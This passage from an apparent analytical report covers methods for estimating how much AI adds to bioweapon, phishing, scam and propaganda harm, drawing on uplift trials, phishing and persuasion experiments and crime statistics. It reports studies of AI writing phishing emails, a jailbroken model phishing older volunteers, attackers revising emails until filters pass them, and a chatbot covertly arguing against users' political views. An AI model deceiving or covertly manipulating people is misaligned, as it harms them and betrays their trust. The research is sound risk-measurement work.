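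Models from the same period thus produced a ratio of about 4.2 on a computer and 1.4 in the laboratory. Part of the explanation is that the expert who wrote the computer test had already noticed what was relevant, described it in the right technical terms and left out the rest. A novice whose cells are dying has to do all of that before a model can help, and then has to recognise a wrong answer and carry out a right one by hand. Hong and colleagues suggest that some of these skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text, which fits the popularity of YouTube in both groups.

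Even on computer-based tasks, novices leave some of the models' ability unused. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them. Many of the novices would have done better by copying the model's answers.

Using 4.16 instead of 1.42 for laboratory work would inflate the attributable fraction from 30% to 76%. But the smaller ratio could understate AI's contribution to planning, which also involves reading, calculation and design.

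### A smaller trial and the case for description

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues gave a harmless three-day task to ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience in biology. The participants had to get bacteria to produce a particular protein. Five used the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five used the internet alone.

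Three people in the AI group and one in the internet group completed every stage on their first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A chemical test then confirmed the protein for three people in the AI group and two in the internet group. Staff gave brief help to anyone who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap.

These results are consistent with either a large effect of AI or no effect. If AI made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded on the first attempt in either group, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the AI group 26% of the time. With five people in each group, the AI group would need at least four more successes than the internet group for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

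Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance. People differ too much in aptitude and motivation, they say, and a single yes-or-no answer is of limited use to regulators and developers. They would rather record which mistakes people make at each stage, how they respond to errors, and where AI helps or misleads them. In an early version of their own study, a model that could see and hear the laboratory kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A success rate would not reveal this kind of error. The error also suggests that one possible safeguard is to have models refuse to give detailed instructions for operating certain equipment.

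Their argument is strong for explaining how AI helps but weak for measuring how much it helps. An observer who sees AI give one participant useful advice and mislead another cannot tell which effect is larger overall without comparing enough people. Hong and colleagues recorded participants' work step by step and also compared outcomes across participants, and the step-by-step records turned out to be more informative than the primary outcome.

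Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that if a determined attacker has only a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the AI group should include at least 100 people, to have a chance of seeing successes that occur about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 would still have a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing no such success. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300 people.

They also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because a task that most of the internet group can do leaves little room for improvement. But if nearly everyone with AI fails too, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, the researchers learn little about the ratio. Romero-Severson and colleagues also propose a good way to avoid both problems, which is to divide the work into stages and let people attempt each one even if they failed the one before. In the larger trial, people who could not grow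 cells never got to attempt the virus task.

### How the trials differ from a real attack

#### AI use in the control group

If people in the internet-only group secretly use AI, the measured effect of AI shrinks. Suppose AI adds ten percentage points to the success rate, and a fifth of the internet-only group uses it as much as the AI group does. The measured difference falls to eight points. In Hong and colleagues' trial, four of the 76 people in the internet-only group admitted to occasional use, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. This problem will probably get worse as AI becomes part of search engines and everyday software, because it will be harder to recruit people who can work without it and to define "the internet alone".

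#### Skill in using AI

Trials measure how much help people get from a model, which may be much less than it can give. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose what had gone wrong. Some people barely used the models. METR adds that others can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. A patient attacker could wait for those tools and would have longer to practise.

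There is limited evidence that using AI better would have changed the result. Participants who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, and uploading more images did not predict success either. But people choose how much to use AI, and those who are struggling may use it most. Testing whether skill in using AI matters would require another trial that randomly assigns people to different amounts of training, such as a four-hour or a four-week course.

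#### Models that age during the study

Participants gained access to GPT-5 with about two weeks of the trial left and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, so the AI group did not receive one fixed treatment. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends using the same model versions throughout a study, which makes the result easier to interpret but means the models are older by the time the study ends. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, about eight months after the trial began.

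#### Steps left out

Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with the materials already in stock. An attacker would have to obtain the materials, set up a workspace without attracting attention, and combine the separate tasks into one process. These obstacles lower the chance of success with or without AI. If the laboratory stage succeeds 5% of the time without AI and 10% with it, but only one attacker in 100 gets that far, the overall chances are 0.05% and 0.1%. AI still doubles the chance of success, but the increase is 0.05 percentage points instead of 5.

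The ratio would also change if AI helped with the steps that Hong and colleagues' trial left out. A model might be better at planning a purchase than at guiding hands-on laboratory work. The trial cannot show how much difference that would make.

#### Novices in place of attackers

Paid students differ from people who want to cause mass deaths, whom no ethical trial can recruit. The two groups also differ in expertise, which is easier to study and may matter more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with university-level training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in a neighbouring field could use AI to fill particular gaps in their knowledge. Experts may also need much less help to reach a dangerous level of ability, so a small improvement for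 an expert could matter more than a large one for a beginner.

Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that participants' previous experience changed the effect of AI, but everyone in their trial was close to a beginner. METR says trials with teams of experts are much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and the work could produce dangerous knowledge.

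### Written plans and the models of 2026

Before the laboratory trials, researchers mostly tested whether AI helped people plan an attack. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with language models and those written with the internet alone. The same year, OpenAI tested 50 biology experts and 50 students. Accuracy was 0.88 points out of ten higher for experts who used GPT-4 and 0.25 points higher for students who did, but neither gain was statistically significant.

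Anthropic's 2025 trial gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no comparable trial by the six other developers it assessed, including Google DeepMind and Meta. Zhang and colleagues report that notable uplift in Anthropic's trials contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.

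Anthropic has since tested people with more expertise. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 PhD-level biologists, those with the model scored an average of 0.64 for their written work, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, although no plan was fully workable. The scores measure quality, and a plan that improves from poor to mediocre may be no more likely to work, so their ratio of 1.7 cannot go into the attributable-fraction formula, which needs probabilities of success.

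Anthropic has expressed more concern in its published assessments as its models have improved. It sorts chemical and biological abilities into two levels. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while one at the higher level, CB-2, could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 at the lower level but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a safety report published on September 1, reached the same classification "with some uncertainty".

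Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again put the model at the lower level. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in these evaluations and shared several of its weaknesses, which limited Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce experts. Anthropic released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as its recent Fable models.

These classifications are compatible with the 2025 laboratory trial, because they concern newer models and combine many kinds of evidence. However, they make it unsafe to use that trial as evidence that current models give novices little help. They also do not provide a new ratio to replace 1.42, because a model can meet the definition of CB-1 whether it raises a novice's chance of success by half or multiplies it by five.

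METR proposes running in-depth trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests that developers apply to each new model. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range of what well-known biology benchmarks cost, and adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place. Staff are harder to find than money, since a team of four spent more than a year on the trial. The proposal also depends on developers being able to tighten a model's safeguards months after release, so it would not work for open-weight models.

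## Experiments comparing AI with human scammers and persuaders

To measure how well AI-written scams and propaganda work, researchers usually randomise the recipients, whereas uplift trials randomise the people doing the task. Some participants get messages from an AI model and others from a person, and the researchers compare how many click a link, install an app or change their minds.

These experiments estimate the success rate per attempt but not the number of attempts, which the researchers set themselves. They are easier to run on a large scale than laboratory trials, since emailing a thousand people takes much less work than training a thousand novices. Choosing which humans to compare with the AI is difficult, because they could be anyone from careless spammers to debating champions. In an uplift trial, the comparison group is the same kind of people without AI.

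### The phishing experiment of 2024

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people in and around universities, offered them a $5 gift card and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They then sent each person one of four kinds of phishing email, chosen at random. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

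| Email | People who clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generic scam, adapted from real spam | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Written by AI | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| Written by AI, checked by a person | 14 of 25 | 56% |

The risk ratio for AI is about 4.5 against the generic email (click rates of 54% and 12%) and 1 against the experts' email. By the formula given earlier, AI caused 78% of the clicks on its emails if the scammer would otherwise have sent the generic email, and none if the scammer would otherwise have hired an expert.

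Both ratios are imprecise because the groups were small. A standard calculation from the counts gives 95% intervals of roughly 1.5 to 14 for the first and 0.6 to 1.7 for the second. The results are therefore consistent with the AI emails being considerably better or worse than the experts'.

The AI tool searched the web for each recipient, then wrote a profile and an individual email, whereas the experts wrote a single invitation to join a research project and sent it to everyone in their group. The experiment therefore doesn't show how AI compares with an expert who researches each target.

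The result depends just as much on the generic email. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing experiments, describes a test on 7,225 students in which the average click rate was 13.3%, but 37.3% clicked on a message that threatened their course registration. If 37.3% had clicked on the generic email in the 2024 experiment, the ratio would have been 1.4 instead of 4.5.

### The cost of a successful email

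Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes to research and write a personalized phishing email by hand, based on four attempts. Their AI tool did the same work for about four cents per email. They calculate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when it targets a large audience.

Their profit estimates depend heavily on labour. They allow 15 minutes for each generic email, 30 for each expert email and one for each AI email. But a spammer writes a template once and sends it to thousands of people, and the experts in this experiment wrote one text for their whole group. The table uses the paper's Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, adds one cent per email for web domains, and shows the effect of sending the same text to several recipients.

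| Email | Cost per email | Cost per click | Cost per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written separately for each person | $1.38 | $11.94 | $508 |
| Expert, written separately for each person | $2.75 | $5.07 | $216 |
| AI, with one minute of human time | $0.14 | $0.26 | $11 |
| Expert, one text for 24 people | $0.12 | $0.23 | $10 |
| Generic, one text for 10,000 people | $0.01 | $0.09 | $4 |

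AI is 19 times cheaper per click than an expert who writes a new message for each target, but no cheaper than an expert who writes one message that suits everyone on the list. Its advantage is greatest when the targets have little in common. The last row probably overstates how well generic spam works, because the 12% click rate comes from an email that mentioned a research seminar and went to people at universities. The rate would surely be lower among 10,000 strangers.

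The final column is the weakest because it relies on the assumption that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment. That is the median rate at which clicks become sales in ordinary online marketing, and Heiding and colleagues used it because they knew of no credible figure for fraud. With AI, getting one payment would cost $44 at the lowest rate they considered, 0.6%, and $3 at the highest, 7.9%. They estimated the average payment at $136, so AI phishing would cover these running costs at any rate in that range. They estimated that building the tool would cost the scammer another $16,120. At the 2.35% rate, he would need about 10,200 targets to earn that back.

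*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, cites an earlier simulation suggesting that phishing paid so little that only highly risk-seeking people would do it. If AI makes phishing profitable, its main effect could be to attract more scammers, which click rates don't measure.

### A test on 7,700 people

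A much larger experiment separates the effect of good writing from that of personalisation. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent phishing emails to about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. The click rate was 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for emails personalised by AI, and 24.2% for emails personalised by people.

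AI personalisation thus multiplied the click rate by about 2.6 compared with generic emails, and cost three cents per message. The gain was similar whether a person or a model had written the generic email, so fluent prose alone seems to have added little, while knowing something about the recipient helped. But AI did less than half as well as people who personalised their emails by hand, whereas the 2024 experiment had found no difference between AI and experts.

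Part of the reason is probably that one AI tool was better than the other. Czybik and colleagues modelled an attacker of modest means, who starts with only an email address, reads the first five search results and runs freely available models on his own computers. They regard 10% as conservative. The human emails also differed, because this time people tailored each one to its recipient.

Some experiments don't compare AI with humans. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, 12 of whom clicked. This shows that such emails can work on older people, but not how many of the 12 would have clicked on an email from a human scammer.

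### Synthetic voices and week-long conversations

Evidence on fake voices is thinner. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) played people the opening lines of scam calls, some in human voices and some in synthetic ones. The listeners knew that some of the voices were artificial, and nobody asked them for money or personal details. The test can measure whether people recognise a synthetic voice, but not whether they would comply with a scam call that used one. To estimate the marginal risk from voice cloning, researchers would need an experiment that would be hard to run ethically. They would have to compare how many grandparents agree to pay when a caller uses a clone of their grandson's voice and when a caller merely pretends to be him over a bad line.

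In romance-baiting, a scammer befriends someone over weeks of text messages and then talks them into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, asked volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, without telling them that one was an AI model. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the scam payment. Of the 22 people who finished the study, 46% installed it when the AI asked and 18% when the human asked.

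Those percentages correspond to ten people who obeyed the AI and four who obeyed the human. Because everyone dealt with both partners, the strength of this evidence depends on how many people obeyed both. By an exact test for paired data, the difference is significant at the 5% level only if all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI. The requests also differed, since the human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app. The volunteers also rated their trust in each partner, and the AI's lead was clearer in those ratings (p = 0.007).

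The human partners came from a university, had six hours of training, and took part as one of their regular work duties. Real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas, so 18% is probably too low for them. But many of them no longer work without AI. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations, and all 34 they asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said ChatGPT was part of their daily work. With a post-AI baseline, a fully automated scammer should therefore be compared with a worker who pastes the victim's messages into a chatbot and sends back the reply.

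Human labour may also be cheaper in these scams, as insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than the models needed to replace them. Senior staff take over to extract the money, and the experiment did not test AI at that stage.

### Debaters, canvassers and donations

Persuasion experiments have compared AI with much stronger human opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

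The AI models moved opinion about 13 points further than the control conversation did. The table shows how the human persuaders compared.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
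| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Even the strongest human group lost, so the result doesn't depend on a weak opponent, whereas the phishing ratios partly do.

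The AI's advantage may depend on typing speed. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached group fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The researchers think AI wins by making more factual claims, accurate or not. They had also disabled copying and pasting to stop the human persuaders from using AI. Workers in scam compounds, by contrast, told Gressel and colleagues that they pasted in scripted dialogue. An organised group with a stock of prepared answers might therefore lose by less than the debaters did.

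The fourth experiment measured behaviour by having either a human canvasser or an AI model try to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, which is correct for the increases in donations over the control group. But some people in the control group gave money too. If that group gave 40 pence on average (an invented figure), the totals would be 61.3 pence with AI and 46.6 with canvassers, a ratio of 1.3. An analyst who wants the share of all donations attributable to AI needs the ratio of totals. The distinction doesn't matter for most scams, because people don't pay scammers who never contact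 them.

### AI and human propaganda

Propagandists usually publish or broadcast their messages, so the natural comparison for AI is material that human campaigners already produce. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven AI models with standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. This suggests that a campaign could gain by replacing some of its advertising with AI, provided that people give the AI as much attention outside a survey. The result is weaker evidence that AI would be more persuasive than a skilled human writer, because advertisements are a modest baseline.

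Older studies suggest a smaller difference. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) cites a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 in which AI was on average about as persuasive as people. Results varied widely with the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The model could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. However, arguing for the conspiracy had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants then wrote, so the people it convinced might not have spread the idea much further. The experiment compared two instructions to an AI, so it doesn't measure whether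 a human propagandist would have done as well.

Persuading someone also requires reaching them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares chatbots with ordinary campaigning by cost, and counts both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. Suppose a campaign approaches 1,000 voters. If 20 agree to talk to its chatbot and 10% of those are won over, the campaign gains two votes. An advertisement seen by 900 of the voters would gain four or five, even if it won over only 0.5% of them, a twentieth of the chatbot's rate.

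### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much reach matters. They built a chatbot, let participants get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each participant's views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

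The covert campaign moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by one percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant, and the open effect was 0.36.

Part of this roughly tenfold difference arose because many people in the covert group never encountered the argument. The subject never came up for 40% of them, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Adjusting for this roughly doubles the estimate, to 0.068 for the people the argument reached. The remaining fivefold difference suggests that a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. In a typical covert conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it totaled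 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical open conversation.

Arguing more often or more forcefully might have worked better, but users would have been more likely to notice. People rated even this restrained version of the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

The one-point effect is measured against an unmodified chatbot, so it estimates what a company would gain by secretly changing the chatbot's instructions. It doesn't show whether AI persuades better than a person. The researchers chose a topic on which they expected opinions to be easy to move, and they paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. Both choices probably made the covert effect larger than it would be on a more divisive subject or in ordinary use. But a company that trained a model specifically to persuade might achieve more.

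### From clicks and opinions to harm

#### Filters

In the 2024 experiment, email programs blocked the first versions of the generic message, so the researchers toned it down until it got through. The 12% and 54% are therefore success rates for emails that get past the filters.

Filters could even reverse the ranking. Heiding and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge 363 phishing emails. It caught 97% overall but only 81% of the 53 ordinary ones from online databases. These percentages imply that it missed ten emails, all ordinary, and caught all 301 written by AI. By the rule of three, which estimates the maximum rate of an event that never occurred in a sample, such a filter would probably let through no more than 1% of similar AI emails. At most about 0.5% of the AI emails a scammer sent would then lead to a click, compared with about 2% of the generic ones.

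Real scammers would adapt, though. Heiding and Lermen point out that attackers can use the same models to revise an email until it passes the filter. The AI emails in the test all came from the researchers' own tool and were probably similar, which may have made them easier to catch. The test also included only 18 legitimate emails. The filter flagged none of them, but with so few, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15%, which would make it unusable.

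#### Payments

A ratio for clicks applies to losses only if the same share of clickers pay in each group. A clumsy email may put off everyone except the most trusting people, who are also the most likely to pay. Suppose 12 of 100 people click on a generic email and two of them pay, while 54 of 100 click on an AI email and three of them pay. The AI email gets 4.5 times as many clicks but only 1.5 times as many payments. Gressel and colleagues asked volunteers to install an app, which is closer to a real loss than a click because scammers use the same step to get victims onto fake investment platforms. However, installing the app cost the volunteers no money.

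#### Paid participants

Study volunteers differ from ordinary targets in ways that can bias the results in either direction. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers expected emails based on their background, which may have made them less suspicious. But only 60 of the 101 claimed their gift card within a week or clicked, so some of the others may never have opened the email. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to stay in a conversation that many would otherwise have ignored.

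If such influences change the success rates of AI and human messages in the same proportion, the rates are wrong but the ratio between them is still correct. Analysts who need the rates themselves, for example to predict the number of victims, should prefer experiments on people doing their normal work, such as the one by Czybik and colleagues.

#### Fading opinions

Most persuasion experiments measure opinions minutes after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the effect of AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

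The harm therefore depends on timing. A conversation the day before an election could matter much more than one the previous spring. A scam needs to work only once, and the victim does not get the money back by changing their mind later.

A change of opinion is also not always harmful. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceit. An AI that wins people over with facts may leave them better informed. To estimate harm, an analyst would have to count only changes caused by false claims or deception, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

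#### The average offender

Few scammers are experts, but few are as careless as the worst spam suggests. The right comparison is a mixture of what the people who now use AI would otherwise have sent. In the 2024 experiment, if a tenth of the AI emails replaced expert ones and the rest replaced generic ones, the baseline click rate would be

0.1 × 54% + 0.9 × 12% = 16%

and the ratio would be 3.3 instead of 4.5. If half replaced expert emails, it would be 1.6.

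With Czybik and colleagues' click rates, AI raises the average success rate only if fewer than about 30% of its emails replace ones that people would have personalised by hand. Above that share, it lowers the average, although scammers might still use AI to save time. For bulk phishing, where nobody would have written thousands of personal emails, Czybik and colleagues' ratio of 2.6 is a better starting point than 4.5 because it comes from a far larger experiment. For an attack on a few chosen executives, the human alternative is a personal email, and neither experiment gives good reason to assume a ratio above 1.

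## Trends and natural experiments

Researchers running an experiment decide how many messages to send, so they can't measure whether AI leads criminals to send more. Records of real crime reflect any extra attempts, along with spam filters and other real-world conditions, but they have no control group. When harm rises after AI becomes available, an analyst still has to estimate how much it would have risen without AI.

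### The rise in American fraud losses

Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% between 2024 and 2025, from $16.6 billion to $20.9 billion, and losses reported to the FTC rose by about 25%. If AI had caused the whole increase in the FBI's figures, it would account for a fifth of the 2025 losses. That share would leave out any losses AI was already adding in 2024, when scammers already had good language models. The FBI first counted "AI Related" complaints in 2025, according to PPC Land, so they can't be compared with 2024 to determine how much of the increase came from AI.

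Complaints rose by 17%, from 859,532 to 1,008,597, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The average loss per complaint rose by only 7%, from about $19,300 to $20,700. Most of the increase in total losses therefore came from extra complaints, which could mean more crime or a larger share of victims reporting it.

Cryptocurrency is another possible cause. Losses in complaints involving cryptocurrency rose from $9.2 billion to $11.3 billion (CU Times, 2026). This $2.1 billion is about half of the FBI's total increase. When the price of bitcoin rises, a victim who sends one coin loses more dollars, and fake cryptocurrency investments may attract more people. But scammers may have used AI in some of these cases, so an analyst can't simply subtract these losses from the total.

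Organised scam centres could also have grown. Investment fraud accounts for nearly half of the scam losses reported to the FBI, and the romance-baiting scams that these centres run usually end in investment fraud. A gang that opens a new compound with 500 workers will steal more money whether or not the workers use AI. But if the compound is profitable only because AI makes the workers more productive, its thefts are attributable to AI.

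A small number of very large losses can also move the total. In 2024, losses of $100,000 or more made up $1.6 billion of the $2.4 billion that people aged 60 and over reported to the FTC, according to Quartz (2026). That $1.6 billion came from at most 16,000 reports. If the number of such losses rose by a quarter and nothing else changed, the age group's total would rise by 17%.

The trend also depends on which statistic is used. The FTC says reports of scammers posing as government agencies rose by 40% in 2025, partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls, but losses rose by only 17%. Reports of unwanted calls were about 48% lower in the 2025 fiscal year than in 2021, according to the agency's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026). Voice cloning became cheap and easy during those years, but that doesn't mean it caused the decline.

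### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series uses the trend before an event to predict what would have happened without it. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, applied the method to the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. They used weekly reports of malicious internet addresses to the website AbuseIPDB and of cryptocurrency scams to the website Chainabuse. For each, they fitted the equation

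Y = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after + β₃ × time since release + ε

Y is the weekly number of reports, "time" counts weeks from the start of the data, and "after" is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. "Time since release" is 0 until the release and then counts the weeks since it. ε is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

| Term | Meaning | Malicious addresses | Cryptocurrency scams |
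|---|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Weekly reports at the start | 3,931,000 | 529 |
| β₁ | Change per week before the release | +14,110 | +4.2 |
| β₂ | Jump at the release | +1,120,000 | +722 |
| β₃ | Change in the weekly trend after it | −16,670 | +10.2 |

The data on malicious addresses begin about 48 weeks before the release. The model predicts that without ChatGPT, there would have been about 4.6 million reports a week by the release (3,931,000 + 48 × 14,110), so the jump is about 24%.

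The estimated effect t weeks after the release is β₂ + β₃t. Luu and Samuel call the weekly decline of 16,670 trivial compared with the jump, but over the 48 weeks to the end of the data, it reduces the estimated effect from 1,120,000 reports a week to about 320,000. However, the decline is not statistically significant, so the data are also consistent with a lasting jump.

For cryptocurrency scams, the jump is about 76% of the predicted level. That is suspiciously large for a tool that scammers had only just gotten access to, although the model can also represent a fast rise over several months as a jump. FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, went bankrupt in the same month, on November 11, 2022. The bankruptcy may have prompted people to report scams or given scammers new victims to approach.

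Luu and Samuel also ran a model that accounts for the similarity between neighbouring weeks and, for cryptocurrency scams, controls for the price of bitcoin. The jump in scams was still about 700 a week, but its 95% interval ran from 58 to 1,342, and the change in trend was no longer statistically significant. Controlling for the price of bitcoin does not remove every effect of the FTX bankruptcy.

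Reports to AbuseIPDB can also increase because more organisations connect their security systems to it. Luu and Samuel warn against treating the results as proof of causation and note that a control series would help to rule out other explanations. An easier check would be to repeat the analysis with false release dates. If many of those dates also produced large jumps, the jump at ChatGPT's release would be weak evidence that the release had an effect.

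Criminals' discussions give some indication of how quickly they adopted AI. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) searched fraud discussions on Dread, an underground forum, for 32 AI-related expressions and found few matches. Some dated from as early as April 2018, and in one category 58 of the 286 matches predated ChatGPT. The small number of matches is some evidence against a sudden, large effect, but scammers can use a chatbot without discussing it.

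### Difference-in-differences

Researchers can use a control series to remove the effect of causes that influence all crime. This method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group that AI could affect with the change in a similar group that it could not.

In an invented example, text-based scams rise by 30% after AI arrives, from 10,000 to 13,000 a year. Comparable offences in which AI is of no use rise by 20%, from 2,000 to 2,400. If text-based scams would also have risen by 20% without AI, there would have been 12,000 of them. The ratio is

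(13,000/10,000) / (2,400/2,000) = 1.30/1.20 = 1.083

and the attributable share is 0.083/1.083, or 7.7%. AI caused 1,000 of the 13,000 scams. An analyst who attributed the whole rise to AI would get 3,000 scams, or 23%.

With data on many places or months, researchers usually estimate the same ratio by regression:

ln Y = a + b × text + c × after + d × (text × after) + ε

Here "text" is 1 for text-based scams and 0 for the comparison offences. The coefficient b is the lasting difference between the two groups, c is the growth they share, and d is the extra growth in text-based scams. In the example, d is 0.080, and e^0.080 equals the ratio of 1.083.

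The method assumes that the two groups would have moved together without AI. Nobody can observe whether they would have, and the result is sensitive to it:

| Growth in text-based scams without AI | Ratio | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.130 | 11.5% |
| 20% | 1.083 | 7.7% |
| 25% | 1.040 | 3.8% |
| 30% | 1.000 | 0% |

The assumption is more plausible if both groups grew at the same rate for five years before AI. If text-based scams were already growing three percentage points faster each year, the expected growth is 23% instead of 20%, and the attributable share falls to 5.4%. Even identical past growth can't rule out a new cause other than AI, such as a faster payment system that helps only online scammers.

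"Moving together" can also mean growing by the same number of offences, rather than by the same percentage as in the calculation above. On that assumption, text-based scams would have risen by only 400, and the attributable share becomes 2,600/13,000, or 20%. Percentages make more sense here because one group is five times the size of the other.

AI may also affect the comparison group. If some thieves give up cheque theft because AI has made online scams more profitable, cheque theft grows more slowly than it would have without AI, and the method overstates AI's effect. If AI helps criminals commit the comparison offences, perhaps by producing false documents, the method understates the effect.

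### Finding a group without AI

A comparison group is hard to find because companies have released AI so widely. ChatGPT became available to scammers in many countries on the same day, and they could use it for almost any fraud that involves writing. Researchers therefore have to look for differences in when AI helped or how much it helped.

Language is one such difference. The first model to write good Finnish should help foreign scammers more in Finland than in Britain, because many of them could already write passable English. Researchers could compare the growth of scams in the two countries before and after that model's release. But a Finnish bank might tighten its checks in the same year, and scammers might switch from British targets to Finnish ones, which would change the figures for both countries.

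Access also varies by country. Action by Italy's data protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. Researchers could use this period to study offenders based in Italy, but counting Italian victims would not help, because the people who scam them may live anywhere. Offenders can also hide their location or use another model. If half of them did so, a comparison with neighbouring countries would show only about half the true effect.

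The date a particular group adopts AI can be more useful, if researchers can establish it. Criminals rarely announce when they start using AI, but one propaganda operation accidentally revealed when it did.

### A propaganda site that adopted AI

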